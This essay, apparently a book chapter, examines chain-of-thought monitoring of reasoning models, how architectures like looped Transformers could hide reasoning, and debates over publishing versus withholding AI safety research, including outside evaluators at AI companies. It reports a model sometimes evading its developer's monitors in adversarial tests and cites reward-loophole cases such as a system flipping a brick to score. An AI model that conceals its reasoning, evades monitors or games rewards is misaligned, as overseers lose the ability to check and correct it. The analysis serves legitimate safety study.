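Herd's reviewer depends on readable reasoning, as does a much more widely supported plan. Many safety researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading the long chains of thought that reasoning models produce. A developer can accidentally ruin this plan, for example by rewarding reasoning that looks polite or by adopting a cheaper architecture. Keeping the plan secret would protect very little, because companies have sold reasoning models since 2024. It would also leave developers unaware that they had readable reasoning to preserve.

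### Christiano's case for openness about agents

In 2023, ARC Evals, a team that tested AI systems for dangerous abilities and later became METR, had to decide how much to publish about language model agents. The team asked Christiano for his view. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) wrote that he thought sharing such information reduces risk even if it attracts investment. He meant test tasks, results and the agents' strengths and weaknesses, along with small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results. When the team described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude that summer, it left out the transcripts and the details of the agents. Christiano thought the team should eventually share much more.

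Christiano worried that people would underestimate AI. A company that thinks its model is weak will spend too little on precautions, and a government will see no reason to act. He guessed that realistic gains in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent. He thought the benefits of publishing tests would outweigh any speedup in AI progress, since the people pushing hardest for progress already know the models well and have the least to learn. His "wild guess" was that sharing would do five to ten times as much good as harm.

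Christiano also considered agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. An agent divides a task into steps that people understand and passes results from one step to the next in ordinary language, so developers can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. He thought that a weaker model was less likely to be deceptive and that people could see more of what the whole system was doing.

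Better agents would still bring powerful AI sooner, but Christiano expected some of the lost time to come back later, as he had argued about human feedback. He guessed that one day of acceleration now would return half a day later, and that a day with very powerful systems to study was worth about two earlier ones. On those figures, the loss and the gain cancel. He was open to estimates from no time returned to 0.9 days, so the net effect could range from losing the equivalent of one earlier day to gaining 0.8. The calculation therefore doesn't show that speeding up agents is good, and Christiano said he would hesitate to do it deliberately.

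He doubted that silence would have delayed the techniques behind agents by much. He reported that several people independently discovered chain of thought within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and that people at OpenAI had discussed it before the company trained the model. The technique didn't spread at first, partly because few people had access to GPT-3 and it didn't yet work very well. Few claims about independent discovery in this debate come with dates, and two months is too short for secrecy to have achieved much.

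One critic accepted the case for sharing test results but doubted that agents' reasoning would stay readable. The critic expected companies to reward models for success on long, complicated tasks, which would lead the models to do more of their planning internally. Christiano offered to bet that the gap between a model's immediate answers and its answers after written reasoning would widen. Written reasoning did become more important, but largely through the kind of training the critic had predicted. A later participant thought internal reasoning was unlikely to replace written reasoning as long as developers kept using Transformers, which are poor at working through several steps without writing them down.

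Another reader feared that companies would compete for the highest score on ARC Evals' tests. The reader suggested publishing only the best score on each task across all models, so governments could still learn what AI could do.

### Would developers choose the safer agents?

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini also argued in 2023 that language agents lower the risk of catastrophe, and they wanted researchers to focus on these agents. Their language agent is much like Herd's and keeps its beliefs, desires and plans in text files. They took their main example from Smallville, a simulated town where a character named Sam Moore wakes up wanting to run in an election and spends the day persuading people to vote for him.

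They thought this design would avoid or reduce three problems. Like Byrnes, they worried that a system might exploit a loophole in its reward function. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it turned the brick over instead of stacking it. A language agent would understand the instruction in English. Other systems learn the wrong goal from their surroundings. One system learned to open chests where keys were scarce, then kept collecting keys even when it had more than it could use. A language agent would know that keys are for opening chests. Finally, people can read a language agent's plans and stop it if they find a dangerous one.

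Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini applied this to an estimate by another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, who had divided the path to catastrophe into steps. They offered two versions of the reduction. All the probabilities assume that someone builds AGI.

| Step, given the ones before it | Carlsmith's estimate | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than AGI that might | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
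| Some AGI systems seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The first version cuts the risk about 200-fold and the second about fivefold, so the result depends heavily on what "very substantially" means. Both versions combine how safe language agents are with how likely developers are to use them. Suppose instead that the risk is 0.05% if the first AGI is a language agent and 10% if it isn't. If there is a 20% chance that developers choose another design, the total risk is about 2%, almost all of it from the other design. Persuading more developers to use language agents would therefore reduce the risk far more than making those agents even safer.

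Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected developers to choose language agents because these agents were more capable and easier to use, and because customers and governments prefer explainable systems. They conceded that systems trained with reinforcement learning might do better at tasks that need practice, in which case money would go to those systems.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also considered whether the language model inside an agent might secretly pursue its own goals. They thought this would be very difficult, because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and it would have to store any long-term plan in a memory that people can read. A commenter answered that companies would train models specifically to act as agents, which would give the model that information, and that the memory might not be in English. Kirk-Giannini replied that the commenter was describing a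 different architecture, and that he and Goldstein had claimed only that some ways of building agents are safer. The commenter accepted that this was possible but said they "would have to convince a lot of people to use language agents alone". Companies did later train models for long tasks with reinforcement learning, and the safety plan then depended on whether those models' reasoning stayed readable.

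### The 2025 appeal to developers

By July 2025 the plan had supporters inside the largest AI companies. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked developers to protect it. The 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, among them Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Four other experts endorsed the paper, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. The authors wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit any company to the plan.

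The plan depends on a limitation of the Transformer. To produce each token, a Transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers. It can return a result to its first layer only by writing a token and reading it again, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. For example, a model with 100 layers that performs one step per layer has to write at least nine intermediate tokens to solve a problem that takes 1,000 sequential steps. People can usually follow the text because the model learned its language from human writing.

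Models also write down some reasoning they could have done internally, but they don't have to, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore presented monitoring as an addition to other safeguards.

They described several ways that ordinary development could remove the benefit. Reinforcement learning may reward only the final answer, so with enough training the reasoning can drift away from readable English. If developers instead reward the model for short or inoffensive reasoning, that reasoning may no longer reflect how the model reaches its decisions. Even rewarding a pleasant final answer can affect the reasoning, since the same network writes both. A new architecture might also reason in latent space, carrying intermediate results forward as long lists of numbers that people can't read. Such a model might not need to write down any of its thoughts.

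Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes. They wanted companies to publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and to consider those results when deciding what to train and release. A company might return to an earlier version of a model if further training had made the model harder to monitor. If it released a model whose architecture made the reasoning unmonitorable, it might explain that decision in the system card.

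They acknowledged that a dramatic improvement in alignment might justify a small loss of monitorability, and they did not ask for a ban. They also warned that firm commitments to preserve chain of thought in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

Publishing the warning carried two risks. It drew attention to latent reasoning as a way to make a model reason more, although the research it cited on such designs was already public. Future models trained on published discussions might also learn that people monitor their reasoning. Both risks seem small compared with the danger that engineers would choose designs without knowing they were giving up a way to monitor models.

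### Developers begin to measure

Researchers soon proposed the tests requested in the appeal. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offered easily computed scores for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considered what a company would need for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Leading AI systems would have to remain similar to language models with readable reasoning, perhaps with a second model translating the reasoning into readable text. The company would also have to show that its model could not cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down.

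In March 2026, OpenAI began reporting a related measure in its system cards. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes the test. Testers tell a model to write its reasoning in a certain way, such as without a particular word, and count how often it complies. A low score is reassuring because it suggests that the model can't easily disguise its reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in only 0.3% of long chains of thought.

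OpenAI also tried to keep automated graders, the models that score answers in training, from judging the chain of thought, but it didn't always succeed. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, explains in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the damage. OpenAI wrote in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that its evidence had made it less concerned about these incidents, but it kept the policy and was working on ways to prevent more of them. This is a good example of what shared knowledge can do, because OpenAI would have had no reason to call the grading an accident if nobody had explained why it was dangerous.

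### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Part of the model uses recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer. Such a model sends information through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*). If the 100-layer model in the earlier example ran all its layers twice for each token, it would need to write only four intermediate tokens instead of nine.

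Developers are drawn to unwritten reasoning because it can cost less. Kahn cites studies in which looped Transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hiding more of the reasoning also makes it harder for rivals to copy and use in training cheaper models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that companies adopted written reasoning to make models more capable, and that the safety benefit was a coincidence. The same commercial motive can now lead companies to build models that write out less of their reasoning.

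OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that monitorability fell compared with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. That is encouraging, but if the flags came partly from reading the chain of thought, a less readable model might receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better.

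In one independent test, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. If the other model succeeded 10% of the time, for example, Astra would succeed about 49% of the time.

Outsiders couldn't tell how much of this came from looping. They learned about the new architecture from a report in *The Information*, and OpenAI's safety overview doesn't mention it. Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which implies that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to a request for more detail by referring back to that statement. Critics therefore had the same problem as Conjecture's readers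 did with cognitive emulation, except that OpenAI had already released the system. A full description might have settled some of their doubts, but it could also have helped rivals build looped models.

Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder even without new architectures, and OpenAI's later research partly supports him. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models can do more without written reasoning when they predict text better, and after some changes in architecture. They expect models to become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent. A company that refused to use looping would therefore probably still lose some monitorability, though more slowly.

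### Why knowing about the plan was not enough

OpenAI clearly knew about the plan, since Pachocki and several colleagues had co-written the 2025 paper, as Gizmodo noted. Publicity seems to have changed what the company measures and reports more than what it builds. OpenAI published an unwelcome result about its most important product, and by November it was testing monitorability during training and before deployment, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The 2025 appeal can't fully explain these changes, because OpenAI had already been studying chain-of-thought monitoring.

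Concern about readability may also have limited the change in architecture. OpenAI's researchers said they had restricted looping to keep Astra's reasoning readable. If that is true, the plan's supporters prevented a larger loss of readability, but outsiders can't check how much looping the company would otherwise have used.

Commercial pressure still determined whether companies used looping at all. The Russian business magazine Инк reports OpenAI's earlier finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one that writes less. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. A company that chooses it pays for all of that extra computing itself, even though everyone benefits from a safer industry.

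Many of Astra's critics worried more about what would follow Astra than about Astra itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had co-written the 2025 paper, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish article, reports at third hand that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also discussed the technique. The red line was informal. The 2025 paper had asked companies to weigh monitorability against other aims, and OpenAI could reasonably claim to have done so.

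Some of its authors later wanted firmer rules. After joining OpenAI, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang pushed for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability. OpenAI fired them around the start of October 2026. Korbak believed he was fired for his warnings about monitorability. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns. The three disputed OpenAI's account. Whoever is right, the plan requires safety staff to discuss their employers' models with outsiders. Balesni said his work on commitments meant talking to third parties every day.

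Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with careful technical specifications. One possible rule would limit how much computation a model can do before it writes a token, perhaps to twice the depth of GPT-4. Such a limit would be easy to state, but rival companies would have little reason to trust each other to keep it unless outsiders could inspect the architecture of their models.

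## Keeping AI research in private circles: Tamsin Leake's proposal and the replies

Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, thinks alignment researchers should tell AI developers almost nothing, whereas supporters of readable reasoning want every developer to know about their plan. She works on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024) asked researchers to share nearly all their ideas about AI only in private, with alignment researchers they trust.

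### Why Leake wanted almost nothing published

Wentworth and Byrnes each tried to separate dangerous ideas from harmless ones. Leake thinks people can rarely do this in advance, so she treats nearly every idea about AI as a possible exfohazard.

Leake thinks it is much harder to build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) than an unaligned one, and that many more people, with far more money, are working on the easier task. She also argues that alignment needs more sequential time, because researchers have to finish some steps before they can begin others, and hiring more people can't make up for a lost year of this work. Alignment researchers need to finish first, however long both groups take, so an idea that helps both groups may still leave alignment researchers further behind.

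Leake also thinks that an alignment plan is only a few changes away from an unsafe one, and that people usually make mistakes when they carry out a plan. She is even more worried about work that makes AI understandable or helpful, because a helpful AI will help anyone, and most people building AI work on capabilities. She expected OpenAI to use any interpretability findings to move faster.

Leake's most doubtful premise is that alignment researchers need other people's ideas less than capabilities researchers do. She reasons that people who think clearly are more likely to take up alignment and to work things out for themselves. She gives no evidence for this, and even a clear thinker can miss a mistake that somebody else would spot.

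Leake answered several objections in advance. To people who say they are only repeating what is already public, she replied that an idea can be more or less widely known, and that drawing attention to a harmful one makes things worse. She argued that labelling an idea as dangerous doesn't help, since readers learn from the label that the idea is powerful. To people who expect their work to have little influence, she said that a small push in the wrong direction is still in the wrong direction. She accepted that silence would make alignment harder to solve, but thought publication was worse.

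The answer about small pushes works only if people know which direction is wrong, and Leake starts from the view that they usually don't. Her case therefore depends on the claim that the average idea does more harm than good, which her critics disputed.

In the discussion, Leake softened her position, saying she wanted people to weigh the decision properly because many published by default and overestimated the benefits. She thought some research was generally good to publish, including decision theory, work on making AI accept correction, and outer alignment (choosing the right goal for an AI). Much of this is close to her own field. One reader doubted that even these subjects were safe, since a theory of agents might help people build agents. Any list of safe subjects is just as uncertain if nobody can identify dangerous ideas beforehand.

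Leake also leaned towards not telling the public that AI is powerful, though she was unsure. She feared that more people would respond by building AI than by becoming cautious, and that a single successful builder could kill everyone. Christiano, by contrast, had thought that governments and companies would take too few precautions if they underestimated AI.

### What readers disputed

One commenter called the proposal undignified. They argued that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that a civilisation's best people can't do their best thinking "under the conditions of paranoid secrecy." They had been studying the basics of deep learning and writing posts about it, and believed this would help them and their readers make better decisions. Another participant told them to keep studying but discuss it only in private messages.

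The same commenter asked where the boundary lay. A program that composes music won't end the world, but it brings money into AI, and the commenter asked whether its developers should stop. The commenter also asked whether Alan Turing should have kept his work on computation to himself. A rule against nearly all ideas about AI either covers much of computer science or requires the kind of judgement that Leake distrusts.

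Another reader thought Leake greatly underestimated how hard it is to advance AI capabilities. Like Wentworth, this reader expected AI researchers to ignore most ideas that lack support from an experiment or a respected researcher. On this view, the valuable secret is which ideas work, and alignment theorists who haven't run the experiments don't know which ones do.

Another critic argued that capabilities researchers outnumbering safety researchers, which Leake had treated as a reason for silence, was a reason to publish. If there were ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, all of equal ability, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up capabilities research by only about 10%. Publishing safety work should speed it up by less than that, while secrecy might slow safety research by half.

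If AGI is ten years away without any safety publications, a 10% increase in speed brings it forward to about 9.1 years. Publishing would then give safety researchers 9.1 years of work at full speed, while secrecy would give them ten years at half speed, equivalent to five. Secrecy does better only if it slows safety research by less than about 9%. The ratio of people working on AGI to people focused on safety may be even more unequal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a film's estimate of more than 20,000 and fewer than 200, respectively. At that ratio, the maximum speed-up would be about 1%.

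This limit holds for typical work but not for an unusual discovery. A participant replied that learning from human feedback had turned OpenAI's text predictors into a popular product, though the critic doubted that this was a good example. Leake's point about sequential work also weakens the calculation. If colleagues can't do the steps of a project in parallel, losing them may slow it by much less than half. But colleagues can still find errors, and an early error can waste every later step.

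In a long reply, one commenter said Leake's conclusion would follow if existing alignment research did almost nothing for alignment, in which case the researchers should simply stop. The commenter thought Leake should defend that claim directly, and asked her for examples of alignment research that had helped capabilities. If the examples were too dangerous to publish, she could show them to a trusted third party, who would confirm they existed.

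### Where would the private discussion take place?

Leake admitted that no suitable place for private sharing existed. She suggested that until one did, people should keep their ideas to themselves or, if they found that too hard, stop thinking about AI and do something else.

One participant argued that a private community big enough to compete with the AI companies would attract spies, but that dividing it into groups small enough to keep spies out would leave too little lively discussion to solve alignment. The same person proposed a forum that would record who opened each sensitive post, alert the administrators if someone read an unusual number, and admit only people whom an existing member had endorsed. Another user pointed out that a reader could leak a post by taking a screenshot. Someone else suggested encrypting each post for named readers, but the first participant said that everyone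 they knew who had used that kind of encrypted chat service had lost their keys.

The long reply recommended a simpler approach that research organisations already use. A small group of people who trust each other can share everything internally, consider what might happen if an idea spread, and then release it in stages. This works for people who already belong to such a group, but another reader asked how newcomers can establish themselves as researchers if nobody publishes anything.

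### How secrecy protects mistakes

Beren Millidge, who had also written about language model agents, published a fuller argument against this kind of secrecy on his blog nine months before Leake's post. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023), he says he once accepted the case for secrecy but changed his mind after seeing it in practice.

He had often heard people describe an idea as extremely dangerous, then learned what it was and found that other researchers had published it years earlier, with mixed results. He thinks secrecy encourages this mistake. Someone who doesn't intend to develop an idea has little reason to spend days searching the literature for it, and may be unwilling to test it because testing would be capabilities research, so they never learn that the idea fails and come to believe that dangerous ideas are easy to find.

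The literature can also mislead people who do search it. Researchers rarely publish failures, so a simple idea that appears in no paper may be one that several doctoral students tried and abandoned.

Capabilities researchers share their findings freely and get quick results from experiments. Beren compares capabilities and alignment research to two markets, the first much more efficient than the second. Secrecy divides alignment research, the smaller field, into groups that can't correct each other, so its mistakes last longer and it falls further behind.

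Secrecy also changes how people win arguments. A researcher who claims to have a dangerous idea seems clever and responsible, and nobody can check the claim. Beren notes that there is no way to bet against a secret. Within an organisation, access to secrets becomes a sign of status, and leaders can defend any decision by saying the reasons are too hazardous to share. In the worst case, they can use secrecy to stop employees from discussing misconduct with each other or to threaten whistleblowers.

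He thinks letting a trusted group review everything doesn't solve the problem, because the group will have too many requests to handle and most of the insights will come from people outside it. Einstein was working in a Swiss patent office when he made his early discoveries, and would have had nothing to build on if a few elite professors had kept physics to themselves. Most of the people who advanced machine learning after 2012 were not yet experts then, and learned from what others published.

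Beren relies on his own observations and names no organisations or ideas, so outsiders can't check his examples. Still, other cases fit his account. Herd withheld a theory for years and later decided it had not been dangerous, and MIRI's researchers had rules against asking each other about their work.

He would allow secrecy only when there is strong evidence that an idea meets four conditions. It must improve capabilities by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference; work on real systems at scale; be new to the field; and have no implications for safety.

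The last condition makes the test nearly useless for a design-specific alignment plan, because such a plan always has implications for safety. The formula for choosing memories in the invented replay plan could never qualify, even if it made AGI possible next year. Leake's rule would keep almost every such plan private and Beren's would release them all, so neither would help a researcher who thinks some of these plans are much more dangerous than others.

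When someone shared Beren's essay on LessWrong in December 2023, readers argued over whether progress depends on large communities. One replied that a field's central idea can be short and come from very few people, even if thousands then work out its consequences. Some readers cited Claude Shannon's theory of information, because they thought nobody else had been close to his main results, whereas several groups had been close to inventing the transistor. A sceptic answered that Ralph Hartley had published related work in 1928, and that Shannon was among the first to face the problem, so others would soon have solved it.

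Keeping an idea secret gains little time if others would soon have it anyway, as with the transistor, but could gain years if the idea is as far ahead of its time as Shannon's admirers say his work was. A researcher working alone will find it hard to tell how far ahead their idea is, and according to Beren, people tend to overestimate this.

### Too few people to check the plan

Daniel Kokotajlo applied a similar argument to AI companies in his 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He argued that a company training AGI in secret will have too few people to check its alignment plan.

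Suppose a plan has a fatal flaw, and each qualified reader has a 3% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one reader notices is about 46% with 20 readers and more than 99% with 200. But if each reader also has a 1% chance of leaking the plan, the chance that it stays secret is about 82% with 20 readers and only about 13% with 200. The example assumes that readers judge independently. Twenty colleagues with the same training and the same deadline will tend to miss the same things, so the small group may do worse than 46%.

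The argument is more urgent for a company training AGI than for a theorist, because the company may depend on its plan within months. A flaw in a theorist's private notes does no harm until somebody builds the system.

### What AI companies withhold

By 2026 the leading companies were publishing a lot of safety research while withholding their designs and some of the evidence for their safety claims. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, for example, left out the model's new architecture. Outsiders can't count the papers that companies decide not to release, so they don't know how much research they are missing.

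Deliberate secrecy is only part of the reason AI labs leave research unpublished. A researcher who described publishing at OpenAI said they had never met resistance to work that drew attention to extreme risks. But they said staff got more credit for putting safety measures into use than for writing papers, and many considered publishing a hassle. According to a second-hand account, Anthropic had the overload that Beren predicted, with much harmless work waiting because few people had both the knowledge and the discretion to decide whether it was safe to release.

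In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing leaks of trade secrets, had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. Information that rivals want can also be necessary for judging safety, as with alignment plans that depend on a particular AGI design.

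### Reviewers whom the company chooses

A company can get criticism of private material without publishing it by letting a reviewer read it and publish a verdict. METR has done several such reviews. It read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, then told the public whether it agreed with the company's reasons for the redactions (METR, 2026). Readers learned more than they would have from Anthropic alone, but had to trust METR about the parts they couldn't see.

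The arrangement was weaker for another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says the report relied heavily on private evidence, including an internal survey and internal tests. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. According to METR, each company could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the evaluators tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. A reader pointed to a footnote saying that a company could leave at any time without the public knowing, and that METR had objected to redactions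 only when it had a fairly strong reason. The reader concluded that METR needed the relationship more than the companies did.

Rivals can also review each other. In August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, the two companies published tests of each other's public models, run with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both companies found problems. The tests required no exchange of designs, so they could reveal bad behaviour but not whether a planned safety mechanism would work in a future system.

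Anthropic has used its own model as a reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude reviewed part of a company risk report in 24 minutes and made three criticisms, which Anthropic published and called fair. One was that Anthropic had removed an informative incident entirely when it could have printed a less specific version. An AI reviewer could ease the shortage of trusted readers, but it is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer if it shares the developer's blind spots or has something to gain from a favourable verdict.

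### Delay and payment for silence

A researcher can also keep an idea private for a fixed time, which reduces both the danger and the benefit of publishing it. Suppose others will discover the idea in four years. If the researcher publishes today, capabilities may arrive up to four years sooner, and safety researchers get a four-year start on the work that depends on the idea. If the researcher waits three years, capabilities may arrive only up to one year sooner, and the head start is one year. Delay is most useful when the researcher tests the idea in the meantime, as Wentworth advised.

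Researchers can make a career by publishing an idea but get no reward for delaying it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, niplav and a co-author proposed paying people to keep dangerous ideas private. They named the scheme Bad IDEA, partly because they thought it would probably do more harm than good in biosecurity. They thought the balance of good to harm was better for AI capabilities.

In the scheme, a researcher writes a detailed description of an idea and uses a program to turn it into a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the description is altered and is practically impossible to reverse. The researcher sends the organisation only the hash. If somebody else later publishes the idea, the researcher sends the description. The organisation then checks that it matches the hash, decides how dangerous the idea was, pays the researcher and deletes the description. The researcher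 can also ask for a partial payment earlier.

The suggested payment is

*dt*/*n* + *p*√*d*

where *d* is the danger, *t* is how long the researcher stayed silent, *n* is the number of people who found the idea, and *p* is the chance that someone else would have found it anyway. Dividing by *n* discourages people from sharing the idea in order to collect several rewards. If *d* is 4, *t* is 3 years, *n* is 1 and *p* is 0.5, the payment is 12 + 1 = 13 units. If three people found the idea, each gets 4 + 1 = 5.

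People might look for dangerous ideas in order to be paid. To discourage this, the proposal offers a second formula, which subtracts (1 − *p*)√*d* instead of adding *p*√*d*. But the deduction doesn't grow with time, while the rest of the payment does, so the formula still rewards people for coming up with dangerous ideas, especially the most dangerous ones. For an idea with a danger of 4 that nobody else would have found, the researcher makes a profit after half a year of silence. If the danger is 100, the profit begins after about five weeks.

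The hash would address one of Beren's complaints, because a researcher who claims to have had a dangerous idea in 2023 could prove it later, and people could compare the claim with what others discovered. The scheme would not help anyone evaluate the alignment plan attached to the idea, since nobody reads the description until payment is due, and the assessors then judge how dangerous the idea is, not whether the plan works.

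### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic gave METR this access in October. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encouraged its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment. Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

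METR's terms are the most generous of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without permission. At the lowest level, where the nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, objected that banks have large teams of examiners and decades of experience with inspection. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up. But a small team can still find serious faults. METR reported that month that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its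 internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

Independence is also a difficulty. Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but it was also discussing arrangements in which nonprofits would use their own money.

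OpenAI signed agreements in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge, because evaluators get only the access each assessment needs rather than an employee's general access. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will test whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning if the model tried to undermine its developers, which is the central claim of the plan to monitor chains of thought. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can report the refusal.

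| Method | Who sees the private material | What they may report | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen reviewer | The reviewer, as far as the company allows | Conclusions, with some of the evidence left out | Whatever the company didn't supply |
| Delayed release | Nobody or a few colleagues, then everyone | Nothing until the release | The whole idea, for as long as the delay lasts |
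| Payment for silence | The scheme's assessors, at payment | Nothing | Whether the related alignment plan works |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | Findings that Anthropic can't veto, with narrow redactions | Model architecture, and anything the six have no time to examine |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six Apollo staff, for four months | Two reports, with limits on confidential evidence and staff remarks | Matters outside the claims Apollo is testing |

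Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR. METR can test how a model behaves and investigate incidents, but it can't confirm from the design that a safety measure has to work. It also couldn't check whether Anthropic was obeying a limit on how much a model computes before it writes a token. OpenAI's general terms are broader and can include source code, but the materials it listed for the first stage of Apollo's work don't include any.

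A theorist whose design hasn't been built has no company to arrange any of this. Someone in Byrnes's or Herd's position has no model for evaluators to test, and would have to find a few capable readers willing to study a speculative plan without pay and keep it secret.
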